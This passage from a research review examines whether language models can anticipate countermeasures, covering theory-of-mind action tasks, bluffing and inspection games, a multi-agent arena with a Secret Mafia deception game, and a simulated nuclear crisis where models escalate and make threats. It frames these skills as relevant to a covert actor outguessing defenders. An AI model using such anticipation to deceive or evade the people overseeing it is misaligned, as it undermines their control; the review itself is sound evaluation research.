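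The human group is also a fairly weak baseline. The participants were crowdworkers who earned about £9 an hour and had one attempt at each task. However, they had all passed two practice tasks, and they used a click-and-drag display because people had done badly with a text version in a pilot study.

GPT-5's success rate varied more across the five story settings than people's did, with a standard deviation of nearly 5 percentage points compared with about 1. With 120 tasks in each setting, chance alone could produce a spread of three or four points, so it may account for some of this difference.

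### Do wrong answers predict wrong actions?

Slater and colleagues also turned every task into a set of questions. The model reads a story in which all the goals come about, and then answers a question about each of them, such as where Olivia thinks the laptop is. It passes if it gets every question right. Because each set of questions matches one task, the researchers could check whether models fail to act in the same cases in which they fail to answer. This is the most direct test of predictive validity found so far, although the criterion is success in a very simple artificial world. The results for the false-belief tasks were as follows:

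| Model | Failed in action after failing the questions | Failed in action after passing the questions | Failure lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59 of 85 (69%) | 172 of 355 (48%) | 0.356 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 of 70 (77%) | 238 of 370 (64%) | 0.320 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58 of 84 (69%) | 222 of 356 (62%) | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 | 28 of 102 (27%) | 62 of 338 (18%) | 0.088 |
| GPT-5 with larger tasks added | 56 of 176 (32%) | 134 of 504 (27%) | 0.054 |
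| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 408 of 408 (100%) | 32 of 32 (100%) | 0.000 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 395 of 396 (99.7%) | 44 of 44 (100%) | −0.111 |

The failure lift measures how much a failure on the questions raises the probability of a failure in action, as a share of the largest possible increase:

lift = [P(fails action | fails questions) − P(fails action)] / [1 − P(fails action)]

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the action in 231 of the 440 tasks (52.5%). It got the questions wrong for 85 tasks and failed the action in 59 of those (69.4%). The lift is (0.694 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525) = 0.356. A lift of 0 would mean that failing the questions doesn't help predict whether a model fails the action, and a lift of 1 would mean that a model always fails the action when it fails the questions.

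Slater and colleagues conclude that failing the questions predicted failure in action fairly well for Opus, Sonnet and Gemini, but not for GPT-5. The two Haiku models failed practically every task in action, so there was no variation to predict. GPT-5 failed the questions for 102 tasks but succeeded in action on 74 of them. It also did about as well in action as on the questions, whereas Opus, Sonnet and Gemini did far worse in action. When the researchers added tasks with four and five goals, which GPT-5 found harder, the questions predicted its success in action even less well. They suggest that models trained to act as agents may cope better with a problem when they have to act on it than when they have to answer questions about it.

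The counts can also be read as showing that Sonnet, more than GPT-5, is the exception. Sonnet failed in action 69% of the time after failing the questions and 48% of the time after passing them, a gap of 21 percentage points. The gap is 13 points for Gemini, 9 for GPT-5 and 7 for Opus. The ordinary correlation between passing the questions and passing the action is 0.17 for Sonnet and 0.10 or less for the other three. By these measures, wrong answers only weakly predicted wrong actions for all four models.

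Noise probably explains some of this weakness. The counts include one attempt per model at each version of a task, and a single pass or fail is an unreliable measure of ability. The problem may be worst for GPT-5, because users can't turn down the randomness in its answers, as Slater and colleagues did for the other models. Repeating the same tasks several times would show how well a model's success in action on one attempt predicts its success on the next.

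Comparing whole models gives a similar result to SimpleToM, where the awareness score separated weak models from strong ones but helped little in choosing among the strong ones. Across Slater and colleagues' six models, the share of false-belief tasks passed on the questions correlates at about 0.81 with the share passed in action, mainly because the Haiku models do badly at both. Among the other four, the order on the questions is Gemini, Opus, Sonnet, GPT-5, and the order in action is exactly the reverse, so anyone choosing by question score would have picked the worst of the four at acting. However, four models can't establish a pattern, and Opus beat Sonnet on the questions by a single task.

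### Ask, tell or pass

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) describes a game in which the model has to decide whether somebody needs information. The model and its teammate B play against C and D. The characters put objects into containers, swap them, and enter and leave the room. The model then learns which character will have to name the contents of a container to earn a point for their team. Before that happens, the model can tell a character something or ask one a question, either of which loses half a point, or it can pass without losing points.

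Suppose B sees an apple go into the bag and leaves, and D then replaces the apple with a ball. If B has to answer, the model should tell him about the ball. If B had stayed in the room, the model should pass and save the half point.

Ackerman tested 28 models. He also tested ten people from online AI alignment groups, mainly to check that the game made sense. When the models had to choose an action without writing anything first, most older models did badly, while the most recent ones matched the people on the tasks about what other characters know. When they could reason in writing first, the best models were nearly perfect.

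To find out why models failed, Ackerman asked some of the better models questions about the same scenes and compared their answers with their actions, again without written reasoning. Six models answered correctly 95.0% of the time when he asked whether the teammate knew what was in the container. These six and a seventh chose the right action 89.3% of the time on the corresponding task. The gap is small, and with so few models it could be due to chance.

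He reports a much larger gap for false beliefs. The six models named the object that the teammate wrongly believed to be in the container 99.7% of the time, but when the seven models had to act differently depending on whether his belief was true or false, they acted correctly only 64.3% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the questions covered only scenes with a false belief, while the action task also included scenes in which the teammate was right. Models often told the teammate even when he was already right, which wasted half a point. A model that always told him would have acted correctly half of the time.

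In another version of the game, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each character knew or believed. The seven stronger models' score on the action task rose from 64.3% to 97.4%, while the seven weakest models' average rose only from 42.9% to 50.2%. The stronger models could act on beliefs once they had them, as o3 could in the persuasion game, but had trouble working them out while choosing an action. The weaker models seem to have had trouble with the choice itself, rather like the older models that couldn't beat an opponent whose next move they knew.

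Ackerman also tested whether models recognise when their own information might be out of date. Suppose the model's own character sees an apple go into the box and then leaves, while the others stay behind. If the model has to name the contents, it should ask B, because somebody may have swapped the apple. No model did notably better than chance at this without written reasoning, though some reached the human level with it. This weakness could matter a good deal for anticipating countermeasures, because defenders often prepare them out of sight, and a planner that assumes nothing has changed since it last looked will miss them.

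### Targets who don't fight back

None of the targets in these experiments takes countermeasures. The opponent who always plays rock keeps playing it however often it loses. Moore and colleagues' bot believes everything it hears, and their human targets were instructed to listen to the other player when making their choice. Slater and colleagues' characters go to whichever room the model sends them to. In Ackerman's game, models that reasoned in writing sometimes lied to an opponent to make him give the wrong answer, but the opponent had no chance to doubt them or check with his partner.

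Failures in such easy conditions are more informative than successes. A model that cannot keep a laptop hidden from a perfectly obedient Olivia is unlikely to do better once she becomes suspicious. But success doesn't show what would happen if Olivia wondered why somebody kept sending her out of the room. She might come back early or ask a colleague to watch the laptop. The model would then have to predict how she will respond to its plan, as well as what she can see.

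Similarly, GPT-5 might be good at working out which documents must stay in the building to keep Ruth from learning of the supermarket chain's planned price cut. But these experiments don't test whether it would foresee that Ruth would find the sudden silence odd and get her committee to approve a matching cut in advance.

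## Strategic games

In a strategic game, each player tries to counter the other's moves, so each gains by predicting the other. A move that worked well for ten rounds may fail in the eleventh because the opponent has noticed the pattern.

Akata and colleagues (2025) did some of the first systematic tests of this kind on language models in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, which first circulated in 2023. GPT-4 and other models played short repeated games, with two options per player, against one another, simple fixed strategies and people. GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma, but after a single betrayal it betrayed its partner for the rest of the game. It did badly in the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to end up at the same place but prefer different ones. A fair solution is to take turns, yet GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite when its partner alternated.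 After a few rounds it could predict the alternation correctly, but it only began to act on this when the researchers told it to state its prediction before choosing.

### Players who make mistakes

A Nash equilibrium assumes that nobody ever picks the worse option. Real players do, though less often when the mistake is expensive. Quantal response equilibrium, which the game theorists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, builds this in. The probability that a player chooses option a is

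P(a) = exp(λ × U(a)) / Σ exp(λ × U(b))

where U is the average payoff the player can expect from an option, the sum runs over all the options, and λ (lambda) measures how precisely the player responds to payoffs.

In the bluffing game from earlier, catching a bluff earns 4 points and a false accusation loses 2. If the opponent bluffs half the time, a challenge is worth 1 point on average and letting the claim pass is worth 0. A player with λ = 0 ignores this difference and challenges 50% of the time. With λ = 1 she challenges 73% of the time, and with λ = 5 about 99%. The opponent chooses in the same way, and his expected payoff from bluffing depends on how often she challenges. In equilibrium, each player's probabilities are consistent with the expected payoffs that the other's probabilities produce. As λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

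The formula gives two reasons to be cautious about using λ as a measure of strategic skill. First, if the opponent bluffs exactly a third of the time, both options are worth the same and she challenges half the time whatever her λ is, so λ can't be estimated from her choices. Second, λ depends on the units. If the organisers doubled all the points, the same behaviour would give half the λ, so comparing values from different games is risky.

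### A benchmark and its correction

In *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) estimated λ for seven models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking. They call these frontier models, though several are the smaller, cheaper versions that companies sell alongside their best ones. The models played 1,855 games against one another and against copies of themselves. The games included the bluffing game, a prisoner's dilemma with messages, a game in which two players try to say the same word, and one in which a player gives a clue to a picture and predicts how confident their partner will be in guessing it. A sealed-bid auction served as a control that requires strategy but, in their view, no theory of mind.

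*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, a later correction published under a new title, re-examines the raw replies and keeps little of the original paper.

| Subject | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffing with a low number | Approaches the equilibrium rate of 0.34 | The equilibrium rate is 0.67, and valid answers (0.48 to 0.64) don't settle there |
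| Kimi K2 in the prisoner's dilemma | Times its betrayals strategically | 78% of its replies were empty, and the software recorded them as betrayals |
| Judging a partner's confidence and bluffing well | Correlate at −0.95 across seven models | Correlate at −0.36 across four models, with an interval from −0.96 to 0.85 |
| Social games and the auction | Almost unrelated | Unknown, because the first figures cannot be reproduced |
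| New wording of the bluffing game | Eliminates bluffing | Leaves one model unchanged and makes the other bluff about eight times as often |
| Comparison with people's λ | Models fall at or below the low end of the human range | Withdrawn |

Most of the errors occurred because Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini often used up the reply length limit on reasoning before giving an answer. In the bluffing game, the software then entered a claim of 1, whatever number the player held. Such entries account for 99.5% of Kimi K2's moves and 86% of GPT-5-mini's. Because these claims were never bluffs, they lowered the average bluffing rate towards the value that the first version had predicted. In the auction, the software replaced empty replies with what happened to be the equilibrium bid, so a model that gave no answer appeared to bid perfectly.

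The missing replies also distorted the scores of the models that did answer. Pechon-Elkins and Chun rate the players much as chess federations do. In the raw records, ratings in the bluffing game spanned 626 points, which would mean the best player beats the worst about 97% of the time. Most of that gap was between the models that answered and the two that mostly didn't. Among the five with usable answers, the range was 190 points. It shrank to 136 once the researchers removed games against opponents that weren't really playing, which means the best of the five would beat the worst about 69% of the time.

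The reported effect of wording was also corrected. The first version reported that bluffing vanished when the researchers described the same payoffs in other words, but the analysis software had counted zero bluffs because it looked for the moves in a part of the record that the reworded games lacked. In the corrected figures, GPT-4o-mini reacts strongly to the wording and Claude Haiku does not. These figures come from ten games per wording, and the new wordings change more than style, since they omit the word "bluff" and add a reminder in every round of which claims are legal.

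For the five models with usable data, λ in the bluffing game ranges from 0.53 (Claude Haiku) to 1.11 (GPT-4o-mini). GPT-4o-mini also bluffs least often, and assuming that each model bluffs at its own fixed rate predicts new moves better than quantal response equilibrium does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the λ estimates for the models that answered are close to 0, although these models cooperated in about nine rounds out of ten. Betrayal always gives a higher payoff within a single round, so the formula presumably assigns a reliable cooperator the same low λ as a player who ignores payoffs. Pechon-Elkins and Chun no longer interpret λ as a sign of strategic ability.

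### Inferring beliefs from moves

Sohail and colleagues used games to study mentalisation, which is using inferences about other people's beliefs and intentions to guide one's own choices. In the Inspection Game, the player acted as an employee for 150 rounds. The employer was a program, fitted to earlier human players, that tracked how often the employee worked and accounted for how its inspections would affect the employee. In rock-paper-scissors, players played 40 rounds each against programs that used level 0, 1 or 2 reasoning. The researchers relabelled the three moves J, Q and Z for the language models, which otherwise tend to favour certain moves because of their names.

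The researchers then asked which of several formal models best predicted each group's choices in the Inspection Game:

- In reinforcement learning, the player repeats what has paid off and has no idea of an opponent.
- In fictitious play, she estimates how often the opponent does each thing and picks the best reply.
- In influence play, she also allows for the way her own choices change what the opponent expects.

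In another candidate, players mix their choices in fixed proportions and learn nothing. Some of the language models played under two conditions, once with only the rules and recent history and once with instructions to predict the employer's choice first, a technique from Akata and colleagues.

| Player | Earnings compared with people | Rounds worked | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 34% | Influence play |
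| GPT-5 | 98% | 34% | Influence play |
| GPT-4.1 | 68% | 5% | Reinforcement learning |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 102% | 47% | Influence play |
| DeepSeek | 66% | 1% | Reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 92% | 40% | Fictitious play |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52% | – | Fixed proportions |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 82% | 23% | Influence play |

Reinforcement learning was the best-fitting model of DeepSeek's choices, but it reproduced them poorly. When Sohail and colleagues had the fitted model play the game, it worked in 66% of rounds, whereas DeepSeek had worked in 1%. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 had shirked nearly all the time, and we can infer little more from their "reinforcement learning" label than that neither was tracking the employer. The influence-play model of people, by contrast, closely reproduced how often they worked, how often they switched and what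 they earned.

Sohail and colleagues say the instruction to predict first improved the models' reasoning about the employer. That fits GPT-4.1, whose predictions were better than chance. But DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, and both models still earned much more than before. For DeepSeek at least, a simpler explanation is that the instruction stopped it from shirking in every round, which any employer who keeps track will punish. Avoiding that punishment could raise its earnings even if it understood the employer no better than before.

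The same instruction had less effect in rock-paper-scissors. DeepSeek's average score hardly changed, but its scores fell less as opponents became more sophisticated, so it did worse against the simplest one. GPT-5 outscored people against opponents at every level and was the only player whose results improved as opponents reasoned further ahead. According to a formal model that infers which level a player attributes to the opponent, GPT-5 usually reasoned exactly one step further than the program it faced. People did this against the level-0 program, partly against level 1, and not against level 2.

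This is the best evidence so far that a language model can find the right depth of reasoning, which matters more than reasoning deeply. But the comparison with people favored GPT-5, which had no time limit and could see a list of the last ten rounds, while people had three seconds for each move and had to remember what had happened. The programs also kept to one level throughout a block, so GPT-5 never faced an opponent that adapted to its reasoning by moving up a level.

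The study cannot show whether the differences between models come from the provider, the size or something else, because it included only four models and only GPT-5 reasoned at length by default. Sohail and colleagues suspect that size is part of the explanation.

### Language models in the beauty contest

In the beauty contest, players choose a number from 0 to 200, and the target is half the average. They also have to find the right depth of reasoning, and the crowd they are trying to outguess changes from round to round. In a small study by Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi, published in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), four versions of the open model Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, played five rounds.

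When four copies of one version played together, the two smaller versions chose numbers within a narrow range, even when instructed to think step by step. The two larger versions started lower and went down from round to round, and the instruction sped up the decline. Natarajkumar and colleagues compare this with people, who, they say, reason more deeply as the game goes on. But Nagel, whom they cite, found no support for that in her experiment. The larger versions' numbers may likewise have fallen only because each round started from a lower average.

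In a second experiment, one model of each size played together, and every player had to predict the average before choosing. The last row of the table gives the average distance between prediction and result.

| Round | Actual average | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 70 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 38.75 | 100 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 38.75 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
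| 5 | 19.25 | 26.5 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Average error | | 31.0 | 14.3 | 22.3 | 19.3 |

Natarajkumar and colleagues conclude that larger models track the average more accurately, but in their own results the 3-billion version came closest. Several predictions look like copies of the previous result. The smallest model gave 38.75 and 26.5 in the last two rounds, exactly the averages of the rounds before, and both larger models gave 70 in round 3. Always repeating the last average would have given an error of 21.7 points in rounds 2 to 5, slightly less than the largest model's 22.6.

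Larger models were better in other respects. They chose numbers that fitted their stated intentions, while the smallest often predicted an average and then picked a number above it, which makes little sense when the target is half the average. They also recognised that their opponents were trying to win, whereas the small models described them as wanting to "stay safe". So the larger models had a more sensible picture of their opponents' goals, but they weren't clearly better at predicting their numbers. The evidence is weak, because there were few predictions, apparently from a single game, but it suggests that understanding an opponent's goals isn't enough to predict their choices.

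### An arena with 944 agents

*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition in which 76 teams entered 944 agents. Each agent was a language model plus any instructions, memory or extra training its team had added. The agents played one another in four games. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide troops among three battlefields, and whoever wins more fields wins the round. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, the players could talk before each decision. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a teammate to the right words on a board. In Secret Mafia, two of six players are secretly mafia and kill the others one by one at night, while by day everyone discusses whom to vote out.

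Secret Mafia is the game closest to a contest between a covert actor and the people trying to stop it. The mafia have to foresee whom the villagers will suspect, and the villagers have to work out who is lying. The mafia won more often than the other roles. One team raised its win rate as villagers from 16% to 60%, while as mafia it won between 88% and 96% of its games. Several teams noticed that their models tended not to lie outright as mafia, so the mafia's success suggests that the villagers were poor at detection.

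Unfortunately, Secret Mafia also had the least meaningful ranking of the games. Half of the games in its final stage contained an invalid move, such as a doctor trying to protect someone already dead. The top-ranked agent in the small-model division made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but an opponent made an error in 129 of them, and 61 ended because an opponent forfeited. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual eight to twelve, which left agents little time to deceive anyone. The organisers conclude that the ranking mostly shows which agents survived other agents' mistakes.

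Colonel Blotto had errors in only 8.5% of games, and the organisers consider its ranking much more trustworthy. The prisoner's dilemma had no recorded errors, but only because the software counted every invalid move as cooperation. Pechon-Elkins and Chun's software had counted empty replies as betrayal, so the two studies would have recorded the same failure to answer as opposite moves.

The best agent across the other three games was a model with 8 billion parameters that its team had trained on the games. It finished ahead of GPT-5, a far larger model that had only received instructions. In Colonel Blotto, a network that was not a language model and had only 6.8 million parameters won 78.4% of its games. However, some trained agents learned to exploit the particular opponents they had met and became brittle against others. One team's agents learned troop allocations that suited specific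 opponents, and in the prisoner's dilemma they ended up betraying everyone.

One team added a layer for memory and deduction about other players to its Secret Mafia agent, and the win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After the team trained the agent on examples from a stronger model, the agent won 45% of its games with the same layer. A record of what other players have said and might believe seems to help only an agent that has learned to use it.

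### The missing comparison with story tests

None of these studies reports how the same models scored on story tests, so we can't tell from them whether story scores correlate with game results. Sohail and colleagues' human rock-paper-scissors players also did verbal mentalisation tasks as part of a larger study, but the main results do not relate these tasks to success in the game.

The studies also differ in how far the opponents resemble someone preparing a countermeasure.

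| Study | Opponents | Did they adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | Models, simple programs and people | The people and models could, while the programs kept to a strategy |
| Pechon-Elkins and Chun | Models, including copies of the player | They could see earlier rounds, but nothing shows how they used them |
| Sohail and colleagues | Programs | Yes, but at a fixed depth of reasoning |
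| Natarajkumar and colleagues | Copies or other sizes of the same model | The larger ones did, the smaller ones hardly at all among copies |
| *MINDGAMES* | Other teams' agents | They could within a game, but teams could not revise them in the final stage |

Only Akata and colleagues used human opponents, although the program in the Inspection Game imitated people. A model may beat other models by exploiting weaknesses that people don't share.

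Two correlations within the studies bear indirectly on the question. One, which is −0.36 in the corrected figures, is between playing the bluffing game well and judging a partner's confidence, which requires thinking about what the partner knows. With four models, there are only 24 ways to pair the rankings. A perfect match or a perfect reversal would therefore occur by chance about 8% of the time, so no result could have been statistically significant.

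Sohail and colleagues checked whether players who more often reasoned one step beyond their opponent also scored higher. Within each group the correlation was weak, at 0.18 for DeepSeek, 0.16 for people and 0.12 for GPT-5, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. The GPT-5 players were all copies of one model, so they could hardly differ much in ability. But this measure of belief-tracking also predicted success poorly among people, who do differ. Noise may be part of the reason, because the formal model had no dominant estimate of the opponent's level in almost half of all rounds.

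Comparing results across studies doesn't help much more, because few models have been tested on both theory-of-mind stories and strategic games. GPT-5, one of the few, predicted behaviour correctly in only 64.4% of the SimpleToM stories, yet outplayed people in rock-paper-scissors. A model can therefore play well despite a mediocre story score, but one model is not enough to establish how the two are related in general.

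### What abstract games leave out

Someone could object that none of this matters much for real countermeasures, because abstract games leave out the knowledge that real anticipation depends on. A player choosing between J, Q and Z can't benefit from knowing how long a merger inquiry takes or that a rival's owners are short of cash. Games also specify the payoffs and permitted moves, whereas the supermarket chain's planners have to estimate what a price war would cost Ruth's company and work out for themselves what the company might do.

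The arena results support this objection. The tiny network that won most of its Colonel Blotto games contains no information about anything else, so success in a game doesn't require the knowledge that a planner needs. The trained 8-billion-parameter agent ranked higher than GPT-5, but few people would choose it over GPT-5 to predict what a competition authority is likely to do.

Changing the wording changed GPT-4o-mini's bluffing eightfold even though the payoffs stayed the same, so we also can't assume that it would behave in a price war as it does in an abstract game with the same incentives. Claude Haiku's bluffing hardly changed, so how well results carry over may depend on the model.

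But knowledge of the past can't replace what the games test, because it is most useful when the opponent does what he has usually done. Ruth has read the same business press as the chain's planners, and may avoid her company's usual response because they will expect it. The planners then need to judge how far ahead she is thinking, which is what the beauty contest and rock-paper-scissors test. Because these games are abstract, a model can't do well at them merely by remembering how the last price war went.

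A bad result in such a game is therefore a reason to doubt that a model can anticipate countermeasures, at least if the model also does badly when it has to state a prediction first. DeepSeek's near-constant shirking would have done very badly against any attentive opponent, yet one added instruction brought its earnings close to the human level. A good result is harder to interpret. Researchers could learn more by having models play two games with the same payoffs and opponents that adapt in the same way, one with letters for the moves and the other described as a price war between two companies. If the models that did best with letters also did best in the price war, abstract games would be a reasonable substitute for more realistic tests of at least this part of anticipating countermeasures.

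## Simulated crises and markets

A simulated crisis or market gives the players roles, resources and a history, so a model can draw on its knowledge of governments and firms as well as its skill at outguessing an opponent. Researchers can also ask the model to forecast the opponent's next move, then compare the forecast with what the opponent does. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) did this with a simulated nuclear crisis.

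### A nuclear crisis in 21 games

Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival powers that loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One side has better technology and more warheads, and the other has a much larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

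Every turn, both leaders pick an action from a ladder of 30 options. Each option has a value in points, but the models see only the descriptions. Some of the rungs are:

| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| 0 | All forces return to their pre-crisis positions |
| 3 | Formal protests |
| 50 | Border incursions and reconnaissance flights |
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 250 | A nuclear test as a demonstration |
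| 450 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 850 | A threat to destroy major cities |
| 1000 | Full-scale nuclear war |

The two sides move at the same time. Whoever escalates further gains territory, and a lead of 5 points on the territory scale wins the game outright. Before each move, a model assesses the situation and its opponent, then predicts the opponent's next action. It then announces an intention, which can be a bluff, and chooses its actual move. Actions at 125 or above have a 5–15% risk of an accident that pushes them up by one to three rungs. The opponent sees the result but doesn't learn that it was an accident.

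Payne concludes that the models show a rich theory of mind, largely because they wrote perceptive passages about what their opponents believed and intended. However, the instructions asked for such passages by requiring the models to judge, each turn, how credible the opponent was and how well the opponent predicted their moves. The passages therefore don't show that a model would consider these things unasked. Payne also did not give the models a separate theory-of-mind test. The models' forecasts are better evidence, because they can turn out to be wrong.

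### How good were the forecasts?

| Model | Forecasts | Mean error | Bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 190 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 280 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 180 | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

A positive bias means that opponents escalated further than the model predicted. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint and Gemini too little.

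The study's main text presents the mean errors as results for games without a deadline, while the appendix labels them as results for the whole tournament. The appendix must be right, because the table contains about 650 forecasts. The whole tournament had 658, from two players over 329 turns, and only about 390 of those came from games without a deadline.

The ladder's rungs are closer together at the bottom than at the top, so the significance of an 85-point error depends on where it occurs. Near the bottom, 85 points is roughly the distance from a formal protest to air strikes deep inside the opponent's territory. Near the top, it is less than one rung. The appendix also counts a forecast as "exact" if it is within 50 points, so a prediction of limited sanctions (20) would count as exact even if the opponent launched a ground offensive (70).

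Payne doesn't compare the forecasts with a naive one, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action, but the published counts allow a rough comparison with the even simpler rule of predicting border incursions (50) on every turn. That rule would be within 50 points of every action from 0 to 100. Payne counts 268 actions at the nuclear level that were followed by another turn, and the final turns of the 21 games can add at most 42 more. No model chose any of the eight options below 0, so between 53% and 59% of all actions must lie between 0 and 100. The rule would be right that often, or somewhat less if a miss of exactly 50 points doesn't count, while the three models together were within 50 points about 59% of the time.

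The rule would miss every nuclear move, so its mean error might well be larger than the models'. Still, a rule that never predicts anything worse than a border incident would be useless in a nuclear crisis, and the models were hardly better on this measure, if at all. Payne has put the full results online, so anyone could run a much fairer test by comparing the models' forecasts with simply predicting a repeat of the last action.

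The averages also depend on the opponent. GPT-5.2's game against its copy lasted 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons (125). Of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 forecasts, 80 came from this game. If its mean error there was 30 points, for example, its mean error in the other games was about 124, much closer to Gemini's than to Claude's.

### The turn before the deadline

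Twelve of the games had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. The worst failures Payne describes come from these games.

In one of them, Claude was close to total victory over GPT-5.2 on turn 11 of 12. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve and predicted a nuclear demonstration (250). GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy major cities (850) and won the game.

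Gemini twice made a similar mistake. In a 20-turn game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more severe action than it took. On turn 19, Gemini predicted all-out conventional war (100), and GPT-5.2 ordered a series of tactical nuclear strikes (725). In another game, Gemini predicted a nuclear threat (350), and GPT-5.2 chose a final warning before a strategic strike (950). Accidents that Gemini couldn't have foreseen then raised both actions to full-scale nuclear war, but even without them its predictions would have been about 600 points too low. In one of these games, Gemini had even written that the false alarms might be hiding a real strike.

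Payne describes this as seeing the danger and failing to work it into the forecast. The models relied on their record of what the opponent had done, but the deadline had changed what the opponent stood to lose by holding back. A side that is behind on turn 5 can hope to recover, but on the last turn it loses unless it does something drastic. Both players knew the deadline, so Gemini could have inferred this from GPT-5.2's position without having seen it take such a risk before. The models seem to have failed to work out what an opponent would want in a situation it hadn't been in before, which is a fairly pure use of theory of mind.

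Accidents probably explain some of the other large errors. The tournament had 46 accidents, and about 57 forecasts were at least 200 points too low. An accident of one to three rungs can add more than 200 points to an action, especially high on the ladder, but Payne doesn't report how many of the large errors followed an accident.

### Did better forecasters win more?

The overall results are weak evidence that accurate forecasting helps a model win crises. Claude had the smallest forecasting errors and won 67% of its games against other models, GPT-5.2 came second on both counts with 50%, and Gemini came last with 33%. Payne cites the link between Claude's forecasts and its success as a sign that the models' reasoning influences their decisions. But with only three models, two unrelated rankings would match one time in six. The match also disappears when games with a deadline are separated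 from those without one.

| Model | Mean error | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

The models' rankings did not match the order of their forecasting errors in either half of the tournament. GPT-5.2 came last without a deadline, although it forecast better than Gemini overall, and Claude came last with a deadline.

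The individual pairings provide even less support. Claude and GPT-5.2 split their six games 3–3. GPT-5.2 and Gemini did too, although their mean errors differed by 52 points. The entire pattern comes from Claude's 5–1 record against Gemini.

Willingness to escalate explains the results better. The rules give territory to the side that escalates further, and in games without a deadline GPT-5.2's average action was 78, compared with 187 for Claude and 183 for Gemini. With a deadline, its average rose to 200 and it began to win. Payne notes that in the open-ended games GPT-5.2 often recognised that its opponent was exploiting its restraint but still held back. Riemer and colleagues would call this poor functional theory of mind. It could also reflect a preference for losing territory over starting a nuclear war, which would not be a failure.

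Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a struggle for the regime's survival, so the scenarios themselves may have contributed to the change in behaviour.

### Predicting a move or predicting a response

Even a perfect score on these forecasts would not show that a model can anticipate countermeasures. The model makes its forecast before choosing its own action, and both sides then act at once, so it is predicting what the opponent was going to do anyway. The opponent can counter the model's action only on the next turn, and the model never has to predict, for each action it might take, how the opponent would respond.

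Some other results bear on this indirectly. Across the tournament, the models made 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"). Opponents backed down on the next turn only 27% of the time. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats. It once wrote that nuclear signalling would show resolve "without triggering immediate response", but Claude escalated at once. If GPT-5.2 expected its threats to work, it was a poor judge of its opponents' reactions. But leaders also make threats for other reasons, such as to justify a later attack, and GPT-5.2 wasn't asked how likely each threat was to succeed.

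A small change to the simulation would provide much better evidence. Before the model chooses an action, the researchers could ask it to predict the opponent's next move after each of three possible actions. They could then continue the game from that position three times, once with each action, and score all three predictions. Nobody can do this with a real crisis, which is probably the best argument for using simulations.

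### Comparisons with human players

All the opponents in Payne's study were language models. A 2024 wargame study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was presented, and couldn't capture meaningful differences in people's characteristics. Those models are now obsolete, but the last weakness would be especially damaging in a forecaster, since a cautious minister and a reckless one may respond differently to the same provocation.

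Solopova, Skorik and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer models in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026). They used four exercises from American graduate programmes in policy and business, about the Middle East, the Arctic, tensions over Taiwan, and a wildfire in the United States. Groups of students had played governments, companies and aid organisations. In each round, a group chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The table shows how often six models chose the same option as the students.

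| Model | Round 1 (63 decisions) | Round 2 (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Random picks from three to six options would agree with the students 17% to 33% of the time. Four models did clearly better than this in the first round, but none did in the second.

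Solopova and colleagues attribute the second-round drop in agreement to models updating their strategies differently from people as a crisis becomes more complicated, but their set-up can't show this. The students learned and discussed the first-round results before they chose again, whereas each model had to give its choices for both rounds in one reply, so it had no results to respond to. Each model also chose for every actor in the scenario, so it never faced an opponent. In addition, the wildfire exercise, where agreement was highest, had only one round, and its absence lowers the second-round figures for every model.

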